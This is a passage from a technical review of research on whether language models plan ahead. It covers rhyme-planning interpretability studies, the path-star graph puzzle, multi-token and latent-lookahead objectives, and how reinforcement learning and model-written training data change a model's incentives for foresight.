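Adding a word that the researchers chose also doesn't show how often the model chooses one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or their method may have missed the features. They also report that, across all kinds of prompts, their circuits gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of those they tried, and that they selected their examples from these successes. The rabbit couplet is therefore good evidence that this model can plan a line of verse, but not that it usually does.

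### Rhymes in open models

Outsiders can't repeat that experiment because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights. Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behavior in the Qwen-3 models, using 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme, or about 80% when counting rhymes that match only in the vowel.

The circuits in the larger models looked much more like improvisation than the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models started the second line with little sign of a plan. Towards the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line" became active and made the models attend to the end of the first line. The models copied features for the rhyming sound from there, which raised the probability of words that rhymed. When the researchers switched on the "near the end" features too early, the models rhymed more than two words too soon.

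Hanna and Ameisen then tried to change the rhyme by suppressing the features for its sound at the end of the first line and boosting those from a couplet with a different sound. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a substantial effect, since these models produce a perfect rhyme only about 60% of the time even without the intervention. The words before the rhyme changed too, by more than random sampling alone would cause.

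To test whether the earlier words in the steered line suited the new rhyme better, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one. They then had the model complete each line while still steering it toward the new rhyme. If the steered line had led up to that rhyme, the model should have found it more easily there, but it did equally well with both lines. Although the largest models showed a slight trend in the expected direction, the researchers conclude that Qwen-3 models plan forward and not backward when they write couplets.

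They did find signs of planning over a few words. In some of the couplet circuits, a feature for a specific word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they boosted such features while the model continued an ordinary children's story, it sometimes added a whole phrase that led to the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Even in the largest model, only about 10% of the texts produced this way contained the word, made sense and had adapted to the word.

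In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyming sounds they collected 105 first lines, using 85 to find the steering direction and 20 to test it. They added the direction at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it.

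Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model. When steered, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the original one without steering. The two exceptions were among the worst at rhyming.

To test for backward planning, the researchers checked whether the second line alone was enough to lead a model to the intended rhyme. After a first line ending in "brick", one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers removed the first line and the word "trick", then had the model continue "And stood for years, enduring every" without any sign that this was verse. They counted how often the new last word still had the intended rhyme sound. All 23 models produced that sound more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

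The steered version of that example ended "enduring sun and rain". After "sun and", most readers would expect "rain" even without knowing the line had to rhyme. The line has adapted to its ending, but perhaps only in the two words before "rain". The test would give the same result whether the model settled on "rain" at the start of the line or just before "sun".

Maar and colleagues also studied how steering changes the choice of ending in one of the models, Gemma 2 9B. In the four couplets they analyzed, two attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the choice between the two endings. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually made a large difference only near the end of the second line.

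### The line break in 14 models

Ma and Rui asked where in the text the information about the rhyme takes effect. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, their probes for the rhyming word were clearly more accurate at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In Gemma 3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

They then patched the hidden states in 14 models. In one of their five pairs of prompts, the first line ended in "fright" or "fear", and the second line began "and hoped that". They copied the state at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the completed line rhymed with "fear". A successful patch gave "and hoped that someone would appear".

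These are the highest rates they found at any single layer in the largest model of each family:

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | near zero |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% | near zero |
| Gemma-3-27B | high in early layers, then drops | 63% |

The state at the line break had a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B. In that model, changing the last word's state changed the rhyme up to about layer 30 of 62. After that, this effect dropped sharply, and changing the state at the line break changed the rhyme instead. In the other 13 models, a probe might find the rhyme at the line break, but replacing the state there made little or no difference. These models continued to get the rhyme from the last word.

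The 63% is an average over five pairs of prompts, with rates from 40% to 90% and a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 78%. So the size of the effect is uncertain, but there is little doubt that it exists. Ma and Rui repeated the test with steering, using far more prompts. Steering at the line break changed the rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases in Gemma-3-27B and almost never in the other two models in the table. Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B, as well as in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

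In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the rhyme information from the last word of the first line to the line break. There, all five attend to that word, three of them almost exclusively. Ma and Rui ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's state replaced and recorded these heads' outputs at the line break. When they inserted only those outputs into an ordinary run, 57% of the lines took the other rhyme, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state. Doing the same with five randomly chosen heads had no effect.

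### Why the studies disagree

In nearly all the open models that can rhyme, researchers can change the rhyme by changing the hidden state at the end of the first line, but they disagree about whether this shows that the model planned the rhyme.

A model with no plan would also respond to such a change. Suppose it attends to "fright" only when it reaches the rhyme at the end of the second line. If the state at "fright" now resembles the one for "fear", the model will pick up the sound of "fear" and write "appear". So an effect at the last word doesn't show whether the model planned the rhyme. Maar and colleagues count it as evidence of forward planning, while Ma and Rui say that such models just condition on the rhyming word. Ma and Rui's more cautious reading seems right, since the sound of a word already in the text needn't represent any later word.

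An effect at the line break is more interesting, but it doesn't prove that the model has a plan either. The five heads in Gemma-3-27B copy information about the sound from one position to another, but the model may still not choose a word until the end of the line. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the line break held features for "rabbit", a word that wasn't in the text. This is much closer to what people usually mean by a plan, as is the result in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where replacing "fight" with "light" also changed the word before the rhyme.

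The difference may come from scale or training. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two Gemma models toward one of two rhyming words, "light" or "night". This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in the 9-billion-parameter model and 50 in the 27-billion-parameter one, less than they achieved by steering from one rhyme sound to another. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models. But size alone doesn't explain where the rhyme information has its effect, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B and showed no effect at the line break. Ma and Rui leave open why the Gemma model differs.

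Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3, and so did Maar and colleagues, so the choice of models can't be the only reason their results on backward planning disagree. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and continued to steer while the model chose its last word. The first line and the steering both strongly influence the rhyme, so they could hide a small improvement in how well the second line leads up to it. Maar and colleagues removed both, so only the words of the second line could point to the rhyme. They also steered with the whole average difference between two sounds, whereas Hanna and Ameisen used individual features and report that their rule for finding them missed many.

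The results are compatible if open models mostly adapt the last few words of a line to fit the rhyme. This would explain why "sun and" leads to "rain", why the two heads in Gemma 2 9B matter mainly toward the end of the line, and why Qwen-3 has features that produce "in the night". It would also explain why Hanna and Ameisen found no clear sign that the models adapt the rest of the line to the rhyme.

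Maar and colleagues also extended their method to questions. In all 23 models, steering the answer from "heart" toward "eye" made "an" more common and "a" less common. They then gave Gemma 3 27B subtraction problems like those in the Qwen tests. One asked how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, with an answer that began "Now there". Steering toward the answer 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers instead wrote "is" for the model, it never continued with "1", so the steering must have changed the number as well as the verb. The result for this question was unusually strong. On average, the number changed from 3 to 1 in only about 9% of cases.

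The same control wouldn't work for the larger Qwen-3 models. When Hanna and Ameisen gave these models the wrong verb "is", the models tended to change the number to 1 to match it, so a change in the number could result from a change in the verb.

### Planning in code

Programs also contain words that depend on what comes later. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025) used two criteria for planning, much like forward and backward planning. A model must encode a future token, and that encoding must influence the tokens leading up to it. They built a partly automated procedure to check both criteria and applied it to Gemma 2 2B on short Python programming tasks.

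The model planned on some tasks and improvised on others, and the researchers found no clear rule for when it would plan. It improvised on a poem task where Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned, and it still wrote a valid poem, so a good rhyme is not evidence of a plan.

The model sometimes planned toward a wrong answer, and sometimes represented several possible continuations and chose the wrong one. Nainani and colleagues found planning in both the base model and the instruction-tuned version, and concluded that instruction tuning refines planning but doesn't create it. They suggest that the tuning may help the model choose between competing plans. This fits with Maar and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on rhyme planning than their base versions.

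Hanna and Ameisen also think that models learn different kinds of planning separately. Planning for "an" uses a different mechanism from planning a rhyme, and a model learns each mechanism only if it lowers the training loss enough. Because "an" is common in ordinary text and couplets are rare, a small model may learn to plan for "an" but not for rhymes. They add that teacher forcing may weaken the incentive to plan, which the next section discusses.

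### Plans that help the next word

Latent planning and pre-caching are easy to confuse because both involve information about later tokens in the current hidden state, but a model can do either without the other.

In "Someone who handles financial records is", the model represents "accountant" at the position where it must predict "an". This representation helps with that prediction, so training would reward it even without the signal from later tokens. A myopic model could therefore learn to plan this way, so the best-controlled evidence for latent planning is not evidence of pre-caching.

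Pre-caching also doesn't require a plan. The sines that Wu and colleagues' model stored for later answers don't represent any future token, and the model didn't adjust its output to prepare for one.

| What the hidden state holds | Latent planning? | Pre-caching? |
|---|---|---|
| "Accountant" when the next word is "an" | yes | not needed to explain it |
| "Austin" when the next word is "is" | forward only | possible |
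| A sine needed for later sums | no | yes |
| "Rabbit" at the line break | yes | possible |

The two are most likely to overlap in the rhymes. At the line break in the carrot poem, the next token is "His", and a model hardly needs to have chosen "rabbit" to predict that. Choosing "rabbit" early mostly helps the model predict later words, namely "like" and "rabbit" itself. The training signal from those words would lead the model to form the representation at the line break.

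But here too, the rhyme may help the model predict earlier words. In one couplet by Gemma 3 27B, Maar and colleagues found that steering toward a different rhyme changed the most likely word after the opening "Now". If the rhyme helps a little in predicting the first words of a line, training on those words could also teach the model to have it ready. Circuit sharing could be another cause, since the model needs the rhyming sound near the end of a line and may compute it at earlier positions too.

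Interventions on a trained model show what a hidden state does but not which losses produced it, so they can't separate these explanations. It would help to run the same steering tests on an ordinary model and a myopic one, both trained on verse. If only the ordinary model had features for the rhyming word at the line break, that would be strong evidence that the training signal from later tokens had produced them.

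## Where next-token training fails to teach foresight, and objectives that add it

The training signal from a later token reaches earlier positions, but it trains a model to prepare only if preparing makes that token easier to predict. Under teacher forcing, the model sees the true earlier tokens, which sometimes reveal the later ones without any preparation. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a small puzzle where this happens, and transformers trained on it did no better than guessing.

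### Choosing the first step of a path

The puzzle uses a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead away from one central node. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms:

```
      9 → 1  → 3
    ↗
  4 → 8 → 2  → 7
    ↘
      5 → 10 → 6
```

The model gets the nine connections in random order (9→1, 10→6, 8→2 and so on), then the start (4) and the goal (7). It has to write the path 4, 8, 2, 7. The numbers are random labels that change from graph to graph.

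Only the step after 4 requires a choice, between 9, 8 and 5. Working backward from the goal, 7, makes that choice easy. Only 2 leads to 7, and only 8 leads to 2, so 8 must come after 4.

Teacher forcing makes the rest of the path much easier than this:

| Node to predict | Path so far | Easiest method |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | trace the arm back from 7 |
| 2 | 4, 8 | find the connection that starts at 8 |
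| 7 | 4, 8, 2 | find the connection that starts at 2 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the method in the last two rows the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

They trained two transformers and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs. These are the results for the largest model, a pretrained GPT-2 Large:

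| Arms | Nodes per path | Guessing | Ordinary training | Path reversed | No true path in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

After ordinary training, the model picked an arm at random. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. (The exception was the graph with 20 arms.)

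Writing the path from the goal to the start removes the difficult choice, because every step then has only one possible answer. The last column shows "teacherless" training, which replaces the true path in the input with identical dummy tokens, so the model has to work out every node from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as if it were working backward. But this training is hard. Of the two smaller models, which started from random weights, one solved only the smallest graph and the other solved none.

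Diffusion language models, which can fill in an answer's tokens in any order, could also start from the goal. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) includes a version of the puzzle in which the model outputs only the first step, so it can't use the later nodes as a scratchpad.

### Why the later losses stop helping

The model chooses 8 at the position of the start node, 4. By the gradient argument, the losses on 2 and 7 can also train the computation at that position. If the hidden state there already held the whole path, later positions could read the next node from it. But they don't need to once the model has learned to follow connections.

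The signal from those losses then fades. If the model gives the true token a probability *p*, and *s* is the token's score before softmax, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}=p-1$$

For any other token, the derivative is that token's probability. When the model is guessing between three nodes, *p* is 1/3 and the derivative for the correct token is −0.67. When the shortcut has raised *p* to 0.999, that derivative is −0.001, nearly 700 times smaller in magnitude. All the gradients from this loss shrink along with these derivatives, including the off-diagonal terms that would reward preparation.

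The loss on node 8 stays large, because guessing among three nodes gives a loss of ln 3, or 1.10 nats. The early decision therefore still provides a training signal, but one that is very hard to learn from. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) instead describes the problem as too little gradient signal for that decision.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step, which left no later nodes to predict and so no shortcut. The model still got only 50.2% right with two arms and 10.4% with ten. The shortcut therefore does harm by preventing the later nodes from helping the model learn the first step.

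They suggest that this help matters because tracing an arm takes several operations, all of which must be right. If the network could learn any of ten operations at each of four steps, there would be 10,000 combinations. Getting three of the four steps right would be no better than guessing, so the loss wouldn't fall until all four were right. They offer this as an intuition about why gradient descent fails and don't claim to have proved it for real transformers.

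The models that fail still pre-cache. The loss covers only the path, so anything a model computes while reading the list of connections can help only with predicting later tokens. To follow 8→2, the model probably uses something like an induction head, with a trace of "8" stored at "2". The losses on the path train the model to store what this shortcut needs, but not what it would need to choose the right arm.

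Something similar could happen in verse. When a model is trained to predict "rabbit", its input already includes the true preceding words, "His hunger was like a starving", which make "rabbit" easier to predict. The loss on "rabbit" then does less to train the model to choose that word at the line break.

Bachmann and Nagarajan expect the same problem in stories, where a model could learn to explain a plot twist from the events before it without learning to set the twist up. They didn't test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure occurs in ordinary text.

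### Learning the task from easier versions

Frydenlund repeated the experiment with 2 million graphs and smaller transformers. None of the 11 runs solved the puzzle with any number of arms from two to five. All of them solved it when the goal came before the graph and the connections of each arm stayed together in order. He later pointed out that this version is too easy, because the model can find the first step by looking back a fixed distance from the goal.

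A few months later, Frydenlund (2025) reported more convincing fixes in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, which kept the connections shuffled but changed other parts of the training. In one version, the goal could be any node on the arm instead of only the last. The model then sometimes had to go from 4 to 8, which takes no tracing, or from 4 to 2, which takes one backward step. Ordinary next-token training on these examples taught small transformers to solve small graphs, even though the shortcut was still available.

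Training on arms of different lengths also worked, as did hiding or replacing some of the true nodes in the input. Frydenlund argues that all of these changes let the model learn the backward search one part at a time. He concludes that the puzzle gives no reason to think next-token prediction is unsuited to planning.

The results refute the strong claim that ordinary training can't learn this task, but each repair stopped working as the graphs grew. Varying the goal succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions closer to the original experiment, with a fixed set of training graphs and the goal placed after the graph. Whether next-token training teaches this kind of foresight therefore depends heavily on the examples.

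Frydenlund also questions whether the puzzle involves planning. He trained models to list each arm's first and last nodes as a pair before writing the path. They learned to identify the first nodes and the last nodes but not to pair them, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the puzzle. Pairing them requires no choice, so he argues that the hard part is piecing each arm together. That seems right, but a model can't choose 8 without connecting it to 7. Whether or not this counts as planning, the model has to do it before the first step, and ordinary training on the original puzzle doesn't teach it to.

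### What is different about chess

A chess network has learned to look ahead without a special objective for it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studies the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess program. The network is a transformer with one position for each square of the board. In puzzles with a single best line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Interventions on the squares involved in future moves also affected the network's choice of current move.

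Leela learns from games it plays against itself. A search explores possible continuations from each position, and the network learns to favor the moves the search ranked highest. The input shows the board but no future moves, and the target is only the current move. The network therefore can't learn to rely on revealed moves the way the path-finding models rely on revealed nodes.

The absence of a shortcut isn't enough to explain Leela's success, since GPT-2 Large also had no shortcut when it had to predict only the first step, and it failed. Leela probably also succeeded because even partial skill at chess improves a network's predictions. The network can learn to capture undefended pieces, then to notice the opponent's reply, and only later to look further ahead. This resembles the easier versions of the path puzzle. Looking ahead helps Leela choose the present move, so it is not evidence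 of pre-caching.

### Losses that include later tokens

Instead of changing the examples, researchers can change the loss. Multi-token prediction, in the form introduced by Gloeckle and colleagues in 2024, adds several output heads to one transformer. From the same text, the first head predicts the next token, the second head the token after that, and so on. With *k* heads, the loss is

$$L_k=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\ln p_m(w_{t+m}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

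where $p_m$ is the probability from head *m*. With *k* = 1 this is the ordinary loss. With more heads, even the last layer has to hold information about later tokens.

In the example above, the second head has to predict 2 from the position of 4, before the model has seen 8. It can't follow a connection from 8, so it has to find the node that leads to 7. Finding that node is also the first step in tracing the path back from 7 to 8.

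Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that one additional head was enough for models to reach 100% accuracy on graphs with two arms of five nodes, after training on half a million examples. Ordinary models stayed at 50% however much data they had. All the models wrote their answers one token at a time using only the first head, so the improvement came from training with the second head.

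To explain this, Huang and colleagues analyzed a heavily simplified two-layer transformer on paths of three nodes. The second head reads the output of layer 1 directly, and its target is the goal, which always appears in the prompt just before the start. This teaches layer 1 to retrieve the goal, after which layer 2 can learn to find the node that leads there. In ordinary training, layer 1 gets its training signal only through layer 2, which at first weights every position equally. This signal pushes layer 1 away from the goal, because the correct next node is never at the goal's position. The researchers saw the same attention pattern in a standard eight-layer transformer trained with multi-token prediction.

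They also tested graphs that branch at every node, so the revealed path never determines the next step. Ordinary models learned this task as data or model size increased, but multi-token models still did better in most settings. The benefit varied a lot between other tasks. With seven heads, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 64.9% on Countdown, which requires a calculation that reaches a target number. On 3-SAT, which requires true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, it rose from 10.4% to 87.5%.

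Huang and colleagues report that the method substantially improves results in mathematics and programming. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, uses a version that predicts the additional tokens one after another. When the model generates text, it discards the extra modules used for these predictions.

The belief state transformer, which Hu and colleagues developed, uses a second network that reads the text from its end. Given the beginning of a text up to token *t* and its ending from token *u*, the model predicts the token after the beginning and the one before the ending:

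$$L=-\ln p(w_{t+1}\mid F_t,B_u)-\ln p(w_{u-1}\mid F_t,B_u)$$

Here $F_t$ summarizes the beginning and $B_u$ the ending. Given 4 as the beginning and 7 as the ending, the model has to predict both 8 and 2. The second prediction directly trains it to work backward, and Hu and colleagues report that the model solves star graphs on which ordinary transformers do no better than guessing.

Teoh and colleagues instead train each hidden state to help predict the next hidden state, and their models solved close to 100% of the star graphs they tried. They also found that the extra losses in the belief state transformer and multi-token prediction made next-token prediction significantly worse.

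### Looking ahead before answering

Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, give the model extra computation as well as extra targets. At chosen positions, the model stops before writing the next token and feeds its final hidden state back in as if it were another token. It does this $\tau$ times. Training then requires these $\tau$ latent states to predict the next $\tau$ tokens of the true text:

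$$L=L_{\text{next}}-\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j=1}^{\tau}\ln p(w_{i+j}\mid w_1,\dots,w_i,z_{i,1},\dots,z_{i,\tau})$$

$S$ is the set of chosen positions, $z_{i,j}$ is the *j*-th latent state after position *i*, and $L_{\text{next}}$ is the usual next-token loss. The latent states can all attend to one another, so a guess about a later token can correct a guess about an earlier one. For example, the first empty cell in a Sudoku might allow 1 or 3, but if a later empty cell in the same row can only be 3, the first must be 1.

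Noci and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers from scratch. They compared latent lookahead with ordinary training and with "pause" tokens, a kind of filler token that adds computation but no extra targets:

| Task | Ordinary | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Finding which node a graph leads to | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
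| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

(The paper's introduction gives 15% for the ordinary model on 9 × 9 Sudoku.) The test set had only 200 mazes, so the improvement there is about six mazes and could be chance.

Greater depth didn't produce the same benefit. On the small Sudokus, an ordinary 32-layer transformer reached 80.0%, while a two-layer model with 15 latent steps, which uses roughly as much computation, reached 89%. Another variant kept the latent steps, but only the last one was trained to predict a token. It did better than ordinary training but worse than the full method, so both the extra computation and the extra targets seem to help.

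### Better signal, or just more of it?

The new losses get more training signal from each text. With seven heads, for example, a model has about seven times as many predictions to learn from. This is a simpler explanation for these improvements than the idea that ordinary training leaves out a great deal of foresight.

On star graphs, the results depend on whether the targets teach the model the individual steps of the search, not on how much signal it gets. Reversing the path raises accuracy from chance to almost 100% without changing the number of targets. Varying the goal works on small graphs without an additional loss term. Ordinary training on more of the original graphs gives the model more signal but no improvement.

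The simpler explanation is more plausible for the branching graphs, where ordinary models improve with more data and the advantage of multi-token prediction is greatest when data or model size is limited. It could also account for part of the Sudoku result. Noci and colleagues had only 3,600 full-size puzzles for training, and each model went through them at least 350 times. Additional targets may have helped the model learn more from each puzzle, and an ordinary model might have caught up with many more puzzles, but they didn't test this.

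The large improvements in small models don't carry over to models that have already had ordinary pretraining. When Noci and colleagues added latent lookahead while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 46.3% to at most 47.0%, and Sudoku didn't improve. Results for a 1-billion-parameter model were also mixed, and each model had only one training run.

Noci and colleagues suggest that pretraining may already have taught these models to look ahead, leaving less for the new objective to add. If so, ordinary text already teaches most of the foresight that these benchmarks need. But they also observe that the pretrained models seem to struggle to learn the new behavior, and a short period of fine-tuning may not be enough to change how a model uses its hidden states. In that case, the results are weak evidence about what ordinary training leaves out.

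## What changes when a model is trained on its own output

Every objective in the previous section scores the model on text that already exists. A hidden state can help predict later tokens, but the token the model favors at one position can't change which tokens come next. When a model trains on text it has generated, each token it chooses affects the rest of the text, and training can reinforce the choice because of that effect.

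### Predicting later text without influencing it

In a 2022 forum post on short-sightedness in language models, Murphy and Megan give an example that separates the two. Suppose the word "this" occurs 10,000 times in the training text. An ordinary English phrase follows it 9,999 times, and the string "~!@" and then a long row of the letter "a" follow it once. The string is very unlikely, but the text after it is extremely easy to predict. A model that chose words to make its later predictions easy would write "~!@" after "this".

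Teacher forcing doesn't reward that choice. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to "~!@" after "this", and treat all the ordinary continuations as one alternative. The average loss at that position is

$$-0.9999\ln(1-q)-0.0001\ln q$$

The loss is lowest when *q* is 0.0001, the true frequency. Raising *q* to 0.5 would increase the loss from about 0.001 to 0.69 nats without reducing the loss on later tokens, because the row of a's would still follow "this" only once in 10,000 times. As in Oesterheld's toy model, training can reward pre-caching and still be consequence-blind.

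A model that ignores the consequences of its output can still write text with long-range structure. In a LessWrong dialogue with dxu about whether next-token training leads to goal-directed reasoning, habryka describes transformers as greedily choosing one token at a time. A reader replied that whether they do depends on how the software picks tokens. If it samples each token from the right probabilities, whole texts also appear with the right frequencies. If "~!@" followed "this" once in 10,000 times in the training text, a perfect model would write it that often, and it would also reproduce human authors' plans as often as they occur there.

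Imitating human writing isn't enough when a model needs a habit that human writers don't. Habryka's example is a problem that takes so long to solve that its statement eventually drops out of the model's context window. Restating the problem every few thousand tokens would make the rest of the solution easier, but people rarely write that way, so pretraining doesn't teach it. Habryka guessed that a few hundred to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach the habit.

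### How a word gets credit for later reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response $w_1,\dots,w_T$, and a person or program gives it a reward. The goal is to raise the average reward, *J*. The basic method, the policy gradient, moves the weights along

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}G_t\,\nabla_\theta\ln p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right],\qquad G_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}r_k$$

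where $r_k$ is the reward that arrives at token *k*, and the average is over responses that the model itself writes. The factor $G_t$ is the total reward from token *t* onward. If the only reward comes at the end, for a correct answer, every token in the response gets credit for it, including the first.

Next-token training uses almost the same formula, except that the text comes from a dataset instead of the model, and $G_t$ is 1 for every token, whatever the token leads to.

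Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model restates a problem in 10% of its responses, as often as human writers do. It gets the right answer 80% of the time when it restates the problem and 50% of the time when it doesn't. Under next-token training, the probability of restating already matches the data, so on average the gradient is zero. Under reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, the average gradient on the score for restating is

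$$0.1\times0.9\times(0.8-0.5)=0.027$$

This is positive, so training makes the model restate problems more often, and continues to do so as long as restating helps.

A later reward affects the choice of a token by scaling the update for that token, since sampling is discrete and has no derivative for a gradient to pass through. Each token's probability still depends on earlier hidden states through attention, so the gradient has the same off-diagonal terms as before, now multiplied by $G_t$. Reinforcement learning can therefore reward a model both for storing something useful in a hidden state and for writing something useful in the text.

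In Oesterheld's Fibonacci example, training removes the extra digits that could have helped the second predictor. If the second predictor read the first one's output, and the first got credit for both answers, training could keep the digits. In written reasoning, a model similarly writes down intermediate results that later tokens can use.

Rewarding foresight doesn't make it easy to learn. A response of 1,000 tokens may get a single reward that credits every token equally, so it takes many responses to identify which tokens made a difference. The path puzzle from the previous section would probably remain hard. A reward for reaching the goal would indicate whether the model had picked the right arm, but GPT-2 Large failed to learn that choice even when training always provided the correct first step.

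*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyzes path-finding theoretically and shows that training with policy gradient produces a model that writes a correct path for every pair of start and goal it saw in training. But the model's paths become less varied throughout training, even after it gets every training problem right.

### An early test with toxic answers

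In 2022, Murphy and Megan tried to detect this kind of foresight in OpenAI's InstructGPT models, early versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions. These models are long out of date, and the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

In simplified form, each prompt asked the model to choose one of two answers at random. Answer A might be an insult followed by conspiracy theories, and answer B "Hi, I am here to help". The researchers compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. Neither letter is offensive, so they first thought that avoiding "A" would show that the model anticipated the words after it.

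Murphy and Megan put about 32 sets of answers into about 25 templates, which gave 1,088 test prompts. Another 1,122 control prompts offered two toxic answers or two helpful ones. They measured each model's preference as a difference in log-odds, which is zero if both letters are equally likely. On the test prompts, three of the four InstructGPT models clearly steered away from the toxic answer. The fourth, text-curie-001, didn't do so clearly more than its base model. All four base GPT-3 models stayed near zero on the test prompts, and the InstructGPT models were only slightly below zero on the control prompts. Murphy and Megan warned that their error bars were probably too narrow because the prompts reused the same few answers.

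They later realized that a model could avoid "A" without anticipating later tokens. The letter is next to toxic text in the prompt, and fine-tuning may have taught the model to avoid tokens near such text.

A commenter raised a broader objection. If the prompt began by describing a dialogue in which the AI assistant never says anything offensive, a good next-token predictor would also avoid "A", because choosing it would make the description less likely to be true. Yet Murphy and Megan's definition would count that predictor as myopic.

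They replied that their prompts contained no such description, and that a follow-up experiment would separate the two cases. It would compare prompts where the letter alone is a reasonable answer with prompts that imply the model should repeat the whole answer. If the model avoided "A" more strongly in the second case, they would count this as evidence that it was giving up accuracy on the next token to benefit later ones.

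This doesn't fully answer the objection, because fine-tuning, much like the commenter's prompt, may have led the model to predict what an inoffensive assistant would write. Such an assistant has more reason to avoid "A" when the toxic words will follow, so a good predictor of that assistant would show the same difference.

A similar problem came up in the discussion of *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI ADS*, which proposes another behavioral test. One participant saw no clear way to tell a model's own behavior from that of a character it simulates. Another suggested testing models on material far from their training text, such as an invented language, where they couldn't simply imitate.

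Murphy and Megan also had to correct how they described the training. They had called it reinforcement learning from human feedback, but OpenAI then clarified that most of these models had gone through supervised fine-tuning, on human-written demonstrations and on model-written samples that human raters had given 7 out of 7. (The method for the smallest model was unclear.)

If a model trains only on its own top-rated samples, each token gets credit for the rating of the whole response, even though the training looks like ordinary next-token prediction. In effect, $G_t$ is 1 for every token in those samples and 0 for every token in the rest. This is the policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a top rating and 0 otherwise, at least while the samples come from the model's current version.

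### When the training text comes from models

Something similar can happen in pretraining, because the web contains more and more text written by language models. The training text is then no longer fully independent of the model. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* leaves open how much this matters, in theory or in practice.

Within a single training run, the gradient works the same way when a model is trained on its own output. The text is still fixed, whether a person or a model wrote it, so a prediction can't affect the tokens that follow. A model's output can influence the next model, depending on which outputs people keep.

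Suppose people publish only the correct solutions from the model that restates problems 10% of the time. Solutions that restate the problem then make up 0.08/(0.08 + 0.45), or about 15%, of those published. If the next model learns to match that share and people filter its solutions in the same way, the share rises to 22%, and then to 31%. After ten rounds it is 92%. No round uses reinforcement learning, but the filtering still makes words that lead to good results more common. If people published everything, the share would on average stay at 10%.

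A second problem arises when a model predicts text that it will itself produce. If all the text of some kind came from the model, predictions of 10% and 90% would each lead to text that confirms them, so accuracy alone would no longer determine the right answer. The essay makes the general point that it is unclear what a model that predicts itself should output.

Removing model-written text from the training data might not be enough. According to the essay, larger models often recognize that they are generating text because their text drifts away from human writing. One reader reported the same experience but couldn't share the outputs, while another wanted a reproducible demonstration in models that hadn't been prompted to say they were AI. The essay also discusses adding more model-written text, chosen to show how a language model should behave, but a model might conclude that it differs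 from the models in those examples.

### Taking away credit for later steps

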